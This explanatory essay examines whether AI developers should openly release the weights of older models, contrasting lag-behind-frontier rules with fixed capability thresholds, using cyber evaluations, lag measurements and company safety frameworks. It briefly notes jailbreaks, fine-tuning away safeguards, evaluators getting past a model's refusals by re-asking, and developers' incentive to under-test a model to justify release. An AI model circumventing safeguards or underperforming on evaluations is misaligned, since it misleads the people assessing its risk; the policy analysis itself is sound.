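# Releasing older AI models openly: relative capability lag versus absolute capability thresholds

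## Opening an older model: the two arguments

A company that trains an AI model can keep it on its own servers and sell access, or publish it for anyone to download. Some companies keep their best model closed and publish an older one after a successor has replaced it. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, published Grok 2, its top model of 2024, in August 2025 and promised to publish the next one in about six months, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. People who judge the safety of such a release tend to use one of two tests. Under the relative test, they compare the older model with others. If it trails the newest models, or if people can already download something as good, publishing it should change little. Under the absolute test, they consider only what the model could help someone do, regardless of its age or what other models can do. The tests give opposite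 answers when a model is out of date but still dangerous.

### What publishing the weights changes

An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, the developer runs many examples through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Anyone who has the weights and the hardware to run them can use the model.

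A model has *open weights* if anyone can download, run and modify them. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the more familiar term "open source" for models whose developers also release the training data and code. This excludes the best-known downloadable families, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models.

The usual alternative is an API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers and receives the answers. The customer never holds the weights, and the developer can filter and monitor requests, fix a fault for all users at once, or close the account. Access on these terms is called a *safeguarded API*. Anthropic automatically screens queries to its closed models for hacking and biological weapons risks, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's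 reporting. Anthropic and OpenAI both require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Users still find wordings that get past the safeguards ("jailbreaks"), and where a developer sells fine-tuning, meaning further training on the customer's own examples, customers can sometimes train the safeguards away.

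A developer who publishes the weights gives up even these imperfect controls. In a 2024 report required by presidential order, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) listed three consequences of publishing weights. First, users can customise the model far beyond what its developer intended, with much less money and skill than training one from scratch would take. They can also remove its safeguards and share the modified version. Second, the developer can neither see what users do nor withdraw their access. Third, users can run the model on machines they own or rent, which keeps their data private but also hides any misuse.

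Nobody can undo the open release of a model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take it down, but anyone with a copy can keep it or host it elsewhere. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still describes such takedowns as a significant barrier to casual misusers. Mistral AI released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7b, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed to be outside any single party's control. A developer can publish a corrected version of a model but cannot make people switch to it. The largest models are the easiest to restrict after release, because they mostly run in commercial data centres, where a legal takedown request can have some effect.

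Wrongly publishing a model is therefore harder to correct than wrongly keeping it closed. A developer who keeps a model closed by mistake can publish it a month later, having lost a month's benefits, but a release cannot be undone. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that DeepSeek now approves hosted service and open weights separately, under a December 2026 policy.

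Many supporters of open weights want this same loss of control, because no single company can then decide who uses a model or for what, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports. Researchers can freely retrain the model, study a version that never refuses, and examine its internal workings. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that this helps safety research outside the AI companies, but concedes that open weights also help outsiders advance general capabilities, probably for the worse. Hospitals can run the model without sending records off-site, and speakers of a minority language can adapt it to a language its developer never tuned it for. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so smaller firms can compete more easily by building on published weights, although Stanford HAI's *On the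 Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) doubts that this loosens the concentrated markets for computing and specialised hardware. Defenders also benefit because more people can probe the model for flaws. The developer can still earn money after publishing its weights. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, can keep selling API access and subscriptions, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains.

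### Marginal and absolute risk

*Absolute risk* is the total amount of risk. *Marginal risk* is the risk an action adds to a baseline, which is whatever would be the case without it. If one airline's planes crash once in every million flights and its rival's crash twice, a passenger on the safer airline runs an absolute risk of one in a million. It is correct to say both that the flight adds a risk of one in a million compared with not travelling, and that it reduces the passenger's risk compared with flying with the rival.

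In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, but the standard is demanding because a new system must be no more dangerous than the current state of the art.

AI researchers still had good reason to adopt marginal risk. In October 2023, researchers from MIT looked at what a malicious user could learn from an open model about making a pandemic pathogen, found the results alarming, and urged policymakers to stop the spread of model weights. They had not checked how much of the same information was on the internet. RAND and OpenAI then ran studies with that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people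 with the internet alone. Those results apply to the models of the time, and the Stanford HAI researchers, who present this episode as a warning, add that a low marginal risk today doesn't prove it will stay low. They proposed that anyone assessing open weights should name the threat, establish the existing risk and defences, and only then estimate how much risk the release adds and how easily defenders could respond. Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody has the data to put a firm number on a model's absolute risk, whereas researchers can give two models the same test and compare the results.

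How much risk an open model adds depends on the baseline it is compared with. A *fixed baseline*, such as a novice with the tools of 2023, stays the same, while a *moving baseline*, such as the best open model currently available, rises as new models appear. The case for opening older models depends on a moving baseline. Compared with the tools of 2023, a strong model from last year may add a great deal of risk, and that amount stays the same however many better models appear.

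### The relative argument

In premise form, the case for release runs as follows.

1. The model is behind the frontier (the highest capability that any model has reached) or behind the best open model.
2. What it can do is therefore already available.
3. What is already available adds no meaningful harm when someone releases it again.
4. So the release is acceptable.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes a version of this reasoning, stating that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. Large developers have included similar reasoning in their safety policies. Williams and colleagues found that, of thirteen companies with published safety frameworks in October 2025, at least six referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI and Anthropic also explained that if another company has released an equally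 capable model with weaker safeguards, strict safeguards on their own models do little to reduce the total risk. These clauses are about relaxing safeguards, mostly on models that stay closed. Publishing the weights is the extreme case because it removes every safeguard that depends on the developer's servers.

The "or" in the opening premise joins two very different cases. Suppose the best closed models lead the best open ones by a year, and a developer openly releases a closed model that is six months behind the frontier. On release, it becomes the strongest open model, six months ahead of the next best. A model can also trail in general ability but lead in one hazardous field. "How far behind a model is, and how that is measured" tests this premise.

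Whether a capability is "already available" depends on who wants it. A paying customer with an ordinary request can get it from a safeguarded API, but someone planning an attack may be refused and lose their account. OpenAI faced a version of this question in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open language model in more than five years. According to AI Frontiers' guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was less capable than the best closed models, including its own GPT-5, released two days later. The commentary considers such a lag too restrictive as a condition of release, because the public would get only second-best models while the best stayed behind paywalls. The section "What to compare with: the best open model or a safeguarded API" discusses which baseline to use.

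The premise about repeated release has a parallel in biology. Some biosecurity specialists see little added risk in one more laboratory working with a virus that several already work with, though Williams and colleagues point out that those laboratories work under strict supervision and AI companies do not. The premise could fail for a single release that brings in new users or a new way to cause harm (see "When a capability is already available, does another release add harm?"). It could also hold fairly well for each release but fail for a long series of them, each a little more capable than the last (see "What happens when each release is judged against the last").

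### The absolute argument

The case against release has the same number of steps.

1. Some capabilities are too dangerous to be freely available.
2. A model's capability does not fall with age.
3. Publication is permanent.
4. So a model above the line stays closed, whatever others have done.

An *absolute capability threshold* is a level of hazardous capability, set without reference to rival models, above which developers should not publish weights. Most people would accept that such a level exists. Almost anyone would place an AI system above it if the system could walk an untrained person through making a pandemic virus. Developers find it harder to say where the threshold is and to show whether a given model exceeds it. "Fixed capability thresholds" covers their attempts.

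The premise about age is nearly self-evident, because a model's weights do not change when better models appear. The model falls in rank but keeps its abilities. In a forum post on downloadable models that are no longer at the frontier, Fabio Frettoli Nimrais argues that as the costs of running and adapting models fall, some of these models become usable by people who could not have exploited them at release. Users can also fine-tune an old model or connect it to better tools, so a test on release day may understate what it can do later.

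An older model may become less dangerous even though its weights and capabilities stay the same. For example, a model that can find flaws in 2025 software is less useful to an attacker once the software's owners have fixed them. "Delay as time to prepare defences" tests how much a developer can gain by waiting. Few dispute, though, that publication is permanent.

The premises do not fully support the last four words of the conclusion. If a capability is too dangerous to be freely available, a developer has a clear reason to withhold it as long as withholding it keeps it out of circulation. Once a rival has published an equally capable model, withholding no longer does that, and the argument needs another reason. NTIA warned in 2024 that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, but did not explain why. Williams and colleagues offer two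 reasons that could complete the argument. Some harms grow with the number of users, and two models with different strengths can do more damage together than either could alone. Both reasons concern how much harm a further release adds, so a defender of the absolute argument who relies on them has accepted that marginal risk matters and is disputing its size.

### Where the arguments conflict

The relative argument, if sound, gives a developer sufficient reason to publish a model, while the absolute argument, if sound, gives sufficient reason not to. Neither argument applies to every model, as the four possible cases show when a model is compared with the best open one.

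| | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Behind the best open model** | Relative argument: publish. Absolute argument: no objection. | Relative argument: publish. Absolute argument: keep closed. |
| **Ahead of the best open model** | Neither argument decides. | Relative argument: no support for release. Absolute argument: keep closed. |

The two arguments do not conflict over weak models. If lag is measured against the best open model, they conflict directly only over a model that is behind it but above the threshold. Such a model can exist only after someone has openly released another model above the threshold. If lag is measured against the frontier, including closed models, the conflict comes sooner, once closed models are far enough past the threshold that an older one is also above it.

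When OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, the two tests led to the same conclusion. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) judged the model both by its absolute capability and against existing models, and concluded that it added little risk. They still advised developers to keep using both.

A year later, the two arguments are less likely to lead to the same conclusion. The Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk. The model is now free to download, and Anthropic argued in September 2026 that this makes it a major cyberattack risk. If Anthropic is right, a model above a reasonable threshold for cyberattacks is already public, and a developer with an older closed model slightly less skilled at them may release it under the relative argument but not under the absolute one.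 *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight policy in several jurisdictions, reports that developers have no common standard to consult. Some have begun to write their own rules using both tests, which "Release rules that combine both tests" examines. "What the evidence supports" weighs the two conclusions.

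## How far behind a model is, and how that is measured

The relative argument begins with the claim that a model is behind, which can mean three things. A model's *age* is the time since its own release. Its *capability lag* is the time since the frontier first reached its level. Its *distance from the best open model* is the difference in capability, not time, between it and the best model people can already download.

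A model's age can differ from how far it is behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released on 5 August 2025, scored about 141. OpenAI's closed model o1 had passed that level the previous December, so gpt-oss-120b was already seven and a half months behind the frontier on the day it was released. It also scored 5 points below Qwen3-235B, an open model that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier.

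A model can also be old and still ahead of everything anyone can download. Google's Gemini 3 Pro turned six months old on 18 May 2026, by which time Google had replaced it. It scored 153.5 on the index, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the best open model with a score, had 151.6. If Google had published Gemini 3 Pro that day because it was six months old, it would probably have become the strongest open model on the index. (The margin is well within the index's error, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro had no score yet.)

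A model's lag is at least as long as its age, because the frontier reached that model's level no later than the day of the model's release. The two are equal for a model that was the best in the world when it came out, and the lag is longer for any weaker model.

### xAI's calendar rule

The simplest release policy depends only on a model's age, and xAI has come closest to adopting one. Musk promised to open Grok 3 about six months after Grok 2 (which he called Grok 2.5), according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, so it would have been about a year old by then. xAI had also opened Grok 1 in 2024, and TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) describes a pattern of opening the previous generation once the newer one is stable.

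xAI had not openly released Grok 3 when the promised six months ended in February 2026. That month, a user on X asked Musk whether the model would be made openly available, and he answered "Yes". *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a short summary of a Reddit thread, reports that users were still waiting a year after the original promise. In July, xAI published the code of its programming tool, Grok Build (Willison, 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*), but that is software for using a model and contains no weights. At the end of November 2026, Grok 1 and Grok 2 were still the only main Grok models with public weights.

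xAI published no safety assessment alongside the Grok 2 weights. The model card, xAI's *Grok 2*, has one sentence about the model, instructions for downloading about 500 GB of files and starting a server, and a note on the licence. The licence restricts commercial use and forbids using Grok 2 to train other large models, as The Decoder reports. European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry lists no training code either. Earlier versions of Grok had produced hateful and conspiratorial output, which Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* mentions among the concerns at the time. xAI may have tested the model privately, but it gave outsiders no results to check.

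A policy of openly releasing each model a year after launch depends only on the launch date. It would therefore apply equally to Grok 2, which may well have been harmless by August 2025, and to a much more dangerous successor.

### Computing a lag

To compute a lag, an evaluator gives a model a test and then looks up the first date on which any model reached the same score. If D is the date of the comparison and T is that first date, then

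lag = D − T.

For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, crossed several score levels that no open model reached until DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On those tests, R1's lag at release was 4.3 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies the same method to 23 open models that each set a new open record on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The lags range from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026.

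The formula measures how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open model. Defenders would rather know when open models will reach the level of today's best closed models, but nobody can measure that until it happens.

Two models rarely get exactly the same score, so the evaluator also has to decide what counts as a match. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better. Since every score is an estimate, it recalculated the index many times on randomly resampled test results. If the open model came out ahead of a closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch AI counted it as having plausibly caught up. The average lag was four months under this rule, and would have been six if Epoch AI had required the open model's best estimate to be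 strictly higher. The looser 5% rule is more cautious for release decisions, because it makes an old model look closer to the frontier and so keeps it closed for longer.

The measured lag also depends on which models count as the frontier. Epoch AI can include only models with enough public results, and the leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable ones. A company that counted its own unreleased models could measure the lag from an internal milestone and publish an older model sooner.

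### The lag in cyberattack skills

A release decision should depend on the lag in hazardous skills, which may differ from the lag in general ability. Since 2023, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it gave its first public estimate of how far open models trail the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model when it was released.

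AISI gave the models 70 tasks, each testing a narrow skill such as finding and exploiting software flaws, working out what a compiled program does, attacking websites or breaking encryption. It rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. A model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both models matched the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens.

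AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack alone. In a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier in cyber skills even when new.

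AISI concluded from these results that leading open models trail by 4 to 7 months. Its earlier internal measurements had put the lag at 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, whose lag on the simulated network must have been at least seven months.

The network result is the weaker evidence. AISI has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, although results on its other networks were broadly similar. When a run stalls, AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show how a model would do against a well-guarded company. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The models' built-in refusals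 had little effect on the tests. V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI gave every model the same token limit, but an attacker may be limited by money instead. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about seventy with V4-Pro. The lags in months don't account for what those extra attempts might achieve.

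In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its figures could not predict whether open models would repeat them. By October, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 nearly had. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) placed it six to seven months behind the frontier on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, while the frontier rose from 157 with GPT-5.4 in March to 162 with GPT-5.5 and 165 with Mythos Preview in April. The lag is about seven months counting from GPT-5.4, the last frontier model that GLM-5.3 beats, and about six counting from the first that beats it. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

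### Why the estimates disagree

GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on Artificial Analysis's general index, four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks, and almost seven months behind on the simulated network. Under a rule that required a six-month lag, a developer could have openly released a model like it by citing the network result, but not either of the other two.

Lags differ even between closely related skills. According to Z.ai's figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models at finding vulnerabilities. It scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The same figures show it clearly behind at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 attack-development tasks in a six-hour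 test in which Mythos 5 completed 247. Averaging the two skills would hide this difference.

There is much less evidence outside cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, but that is little help in assessing biological weapons risk. A developer that wanted to apply a lag rule to biology would have very little data for calculating the lag.

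Estimates of the lag also differ depending on whether developers could have seen the test questions. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 dated comparisons, open models in 2026 were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. Each comparison takes a score level, usually at intervals of five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross it. The lag is probably longer on private tests because developers of open models train more heavily on the kind of question that public benchmarks contain, or do not fully remove the questions themselves from the training data. Epoch AI gives a similar reason for thinking its own four-month estimate may be too short.

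The lags measured on private tests could be too long, however. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Some private tests have also been partly exposed to the developers of closed models, which may have raised those models' scores. I expect the true lag to be between the two sets of figures, though possibly nearer the private ones for real-world work, where nobody can train on the exact task in advance.

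Estimates also depend on elicitation, which is how hard testers work to get a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. Under a lag rule, a developer that wants to release an old model benefits from testing it poorly, because a lower score matches an earlier frontier model and makes the lag look longer. If outsiders later get better performance from the published weights, the estimated lag shrinks after the developer has already relied on it to justify the release.

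The estimates also differ on whether open models are catching up. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills was narrowing, and the lags on Artificial Analysis's index have shrunk since the end of 2024. But Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months for January 2023 to October 2025 to four months in early 2026. The comparison of 17 benchmarks also shows the gap growing since January 2025.

### What a lag rule permits

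Suppose a developer could measure lag perfectly and adopted the rule "publish a model once it is L months behind the frontier". Let H be some level of hazardous capability and T the date the frontier first reaches it.

- Before T + L, the rule forbids every model at or above H. The frontier reached H at T, and anything higher at T or later, so no such model can be L months behind yet.
- At T + L, a model exactly at H is L months behind, and the rule permits its release.
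- More capable models become eligible in turn, each of them L months after the frontier reached its level.

The most capable model that the rule permits is therefore always at the level the frontier had reached L months ago. The rule applies in the same way whether H is the ability to write a sonnet or the ability to plan a pandemic. A larger L delays the date when permitted models reach H, but no finite L prevents it unless the frontier never reaches H. A developer can still decline to publish a permitted model, but it is then relying on some other test.

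The scores on Epoch AI's cyber index show how this works with dates. Each level becomes eligible for release as follows.

| Level on the cyber index | Frontier reaches it | Six-month rule permits it | Twelve-month rule permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157 (GPT-5.4) | March 2026 | September 2026 | March 2027 |
| 165 (Claude Mythos Preview) | April 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 |
| 171 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra) | By October 2026 | By April 2027 | By October 2027 |

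Suppose, for illustration, that the absolute threshold is 165. A six-month rule would keep models at that level closed until October 2026, and a twelve-month rule until April 2027. The absolute test would keep them closed indefinitely.

A calendar rule, such as releasing a model once it is twelve months old, has the same defect, because every model eventually reaches that age. The wait is at least as long as waiting until the model is twelve months behind, since a model's lag is never shorter than its age. Under a lag rule, an error in measuring the lag moves the release date by the same amount. For a model like GLM-5.2, measuring lag with a general index instead of a simulated network attack would move the date by more than three months.

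### What a lag in months can hide

In the table, the six-month rule permits a score of 157 in September 2026 and 165 in October. The frontier made most of that jump within a few weeks, and the rule delays such jumps in capability by six months without making them more gradual.

A lag also doesn't measure how far the frontier has advanced since passing a model's level. In October 2026, the top score on Epoch AI's general index was 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, more than the earlier trend would have predicted. Its release put every older model five points further from the frontier without changing their lags. A model can therefore be only a few months behind and still be much weaker. CAISI, the US government's testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but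 was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

How much capability a month represents depends on the speed of progress. The independent evaluator METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, counted in the hours a human would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data and finds open models about 4.4 months behind, with the task length of closed models doubling every 5.5 months. The ratio between closed and open task lengths is then

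2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74,

so closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed at 4.4, the ratio would be about 2.8. Anyone who followed only the lag would see no change.

On Epoch AI's general index, too, the gap left by a twelve-month rule depends on how fast the frontier advances. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the rule keeps the best publishable model about 14 points behind. But between GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, at 159, and Fable 5.2 in November, at 174, the frontier rose 15 points in less than seven months. (Epoch AI re-estimates its scores as results come in, so the comparison is rough.) If that pace continued for a year, the rule would keep publishable models about 27 points behind, and over the following year it would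 let developers publish models that made up those 27 points.

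## Fixed capability thresholds

Under a lag rule, a developer may eventually publish any capability that the frontier reaches. To withhold some capabilities permanently, a developer needs a limit that doesn't depend on the frontier. Most companies with a safety policy set one using a *capability threshold*, a level of performance at which the company must act, for example by adding safeguards or halting development. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts these thresholds with established risk management, where the criteria are usually based on an explicit method for deciding how much risk is tolerable.

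### Capability, risk and compute

A *risk threshold* combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, for example "no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people". Two equally capable models can fall on opposite sides of the threshold if one has much weaker safeguards. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting AI systems by expected harm, calculated by multiplying the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

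People ultimately care about risk, but the risk of rare catastrophes is hard to estimate. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that such estimates rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range when a developer needs a specific threshold. Developers can at least test a model's capabilities, although capability is an imperfect substitute for risk.

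A *compute threshold* is a set amount of computation used in training. The EU AI Act uses one to pick out models for closer scrutiny, as did a US executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025. It is a convenient first filter because a developer knows how much computation a model used before running any tests, but it is a poor guide to whether an old model is safe to publish. The amount used in training stays the same while users make the model more capable, and a dangerous model doesn't necessarily need a large training run.

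### Two thresholds in use

OpenAI set the thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025 and was still applying them in September 2026. Each field has a "High" and a "Critical" level. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a model that reaches High, and even during development if the model reaches Critical. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

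In biology and chemistry, a model counts as High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that attackers can use in practice. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

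High is the level that matters for open weights, because publishing the weights largely removes the safeguards that level requires. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model, Astra. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Astra's arrival made Sol an older model, and so a candidate for release under the relative argument, but Sol is still as far above the High threshold as before.

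Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by tracing the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifying the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls each of these thresholds a Critical Capability Level. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels for harms that are significant but less severe.

### The comparison inside an absolute threshold

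OpenAI's biological threshold measures how much better a novice does with the model than the same novice would do with the tools of 2021. A model crosses the Berkeley researchers' threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it is substantially more useful for malicious purposes than internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals. Both thresholds are comparisons, but they count as absolute because the baseline is fixed, so another company's release cannot change the result.

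OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity is less clear, because it refers to "existing" bottlenecks and gives no year. If an open model had already removed a bottleneck, an evaluator could argue that the bottleneck no longer exists, so a second model with the same skill does not remove it. The Critical threshold avoids this problem because it describes only what the model can do.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) defines a *pre-AI baseline* as a fixed baseline that excludes modern AI systems, and a *post-AI baseline* as a moving one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

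The choice can reverse a decision. Let p(m) be the chance that a novice completes some dangerous task with model m, p₀ the chance with pre-AI tools, p(b) the chance with the best model already available, and T the largest uplift the developer will accept. The two rules are then

pre-AI: p(m) − p₀ ≤ T

post-AI: p(m) − p(b) ≤ T.

In an invented example, the success rate is 5% at the pre-AI baseline (p₀), 25% at the post-AI baseline (p(b)) and 30% with the model under review, and the largest increase allowed (T) is 10 percentage points. The model fails against the pre-AI baseline because it adds 25 points, but passes against the post-AI baseline because it adds only 5. Changing the baseline raises the highest success rate the developer will accept from 15% to 35%, although T stays the same.

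A developer could make this switch without changing its stated threshold. It could then report a smaller uplift for this year's model than for last year's weaker one, and outsiders comparing the two reports would think the risk had fallen. Alaga and Chen therefore ask developers to state which baseline they use. They also want developers to be ready to reduce the total risk from all models by the time it becomes unacceptable, since each model may look safe on a post-AI baseline even when the total risk is too high.

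In the comments on the forum post *marginal risk is bs*, a reader disputes the suggestion that one developer's marginal risk is only three to ten times lower than the total risk. The reader imagines three developers, each with an independent 80% risk. If that is the risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. With only two developers, it would be 96%. The third developer therefore adds 3.2 points, about a thirtieth of the total, but would add 80 points if there were no others.

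The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the baselines that the industry body's members were using in June 2025.

| Developer | Baseline in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fixed at 2023 when assessing a model before safeguards |
| OpenAI | Fixed at 2021 for biology; competitors' models can affect the safeguards required |
| Google | Other widely available models can affect the security level |
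| Microsoft | Moving: currently available tools and information, including open-weight models |
| Meta | Moving: existing tools and resources, including other frontier models |
| Amazon | Unclear: "other publicly available research or existing tools" |

Some companies appear to use both fixed and moving baselines because they make two decisions in sequence. They first ask whether a model has a capability that could enable extreme harm, which they can judge against a fixed baseline. If it does, they ask whether it is acceptable to deploy with the planned safeguards, which they can judge against a moving one. Google DeepMind does something close to this. It tests a model against its critical levels, but when it judges the remaining risk, it may consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered the company's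 score for defining its risk tolerance after an earlier version of its framework allowed such comparisons. ("What happens when each release is judged against the last" covers these clauses.) Anthropic has ruled them out for part of its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company will keep a minimum set of protections on models past its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

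The Frontier Model Forum gives reasons for not fixing the baseline forever. A company that holds to a 2023 standard may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and may be unable to maintain that standard unless the whole industry or governments do the same. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. These are good reasons to review a baseline publicly from time to time, but they don't support raising it automatically with each release.

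A developer who chooses a post-AI baseline still has to decide whose models to include. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) asks whether a company should count its own models or only its competitors', and whether it should count models it expects competitors to release. If companies count expected models, each could behave recklessly because it assumes the others will. For an older model, the result depends on whether the company counts its own models, because the closed successor is nearly always better. The section "What to compare with: the best open model or a safeguarded API" discusses this choice.

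### The Berkeley recommendations

Raman and colleagues wrote for companies and governments that had promised, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They accept that comparing a new language model with others can be informative, but they reject a rule that only requires each open release to be not much riskier than the last. Because open models stay in circulation and more come out each year, they argue that treating existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in the total risk. They call such a policy a "slippery slope" and bad risk management, and add that an unaddressed danger does not justify creating a similar one.

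This argument concerns a series of releases. It gives a developer a reason not to adopt the comparison as a policy, but it doesn't show that any particular release adds much harm. A company openly releasing one old model that is weaker than several public ones could accept the Berkeley researchers' whole argument about slopes and still ask what harm this release would do.

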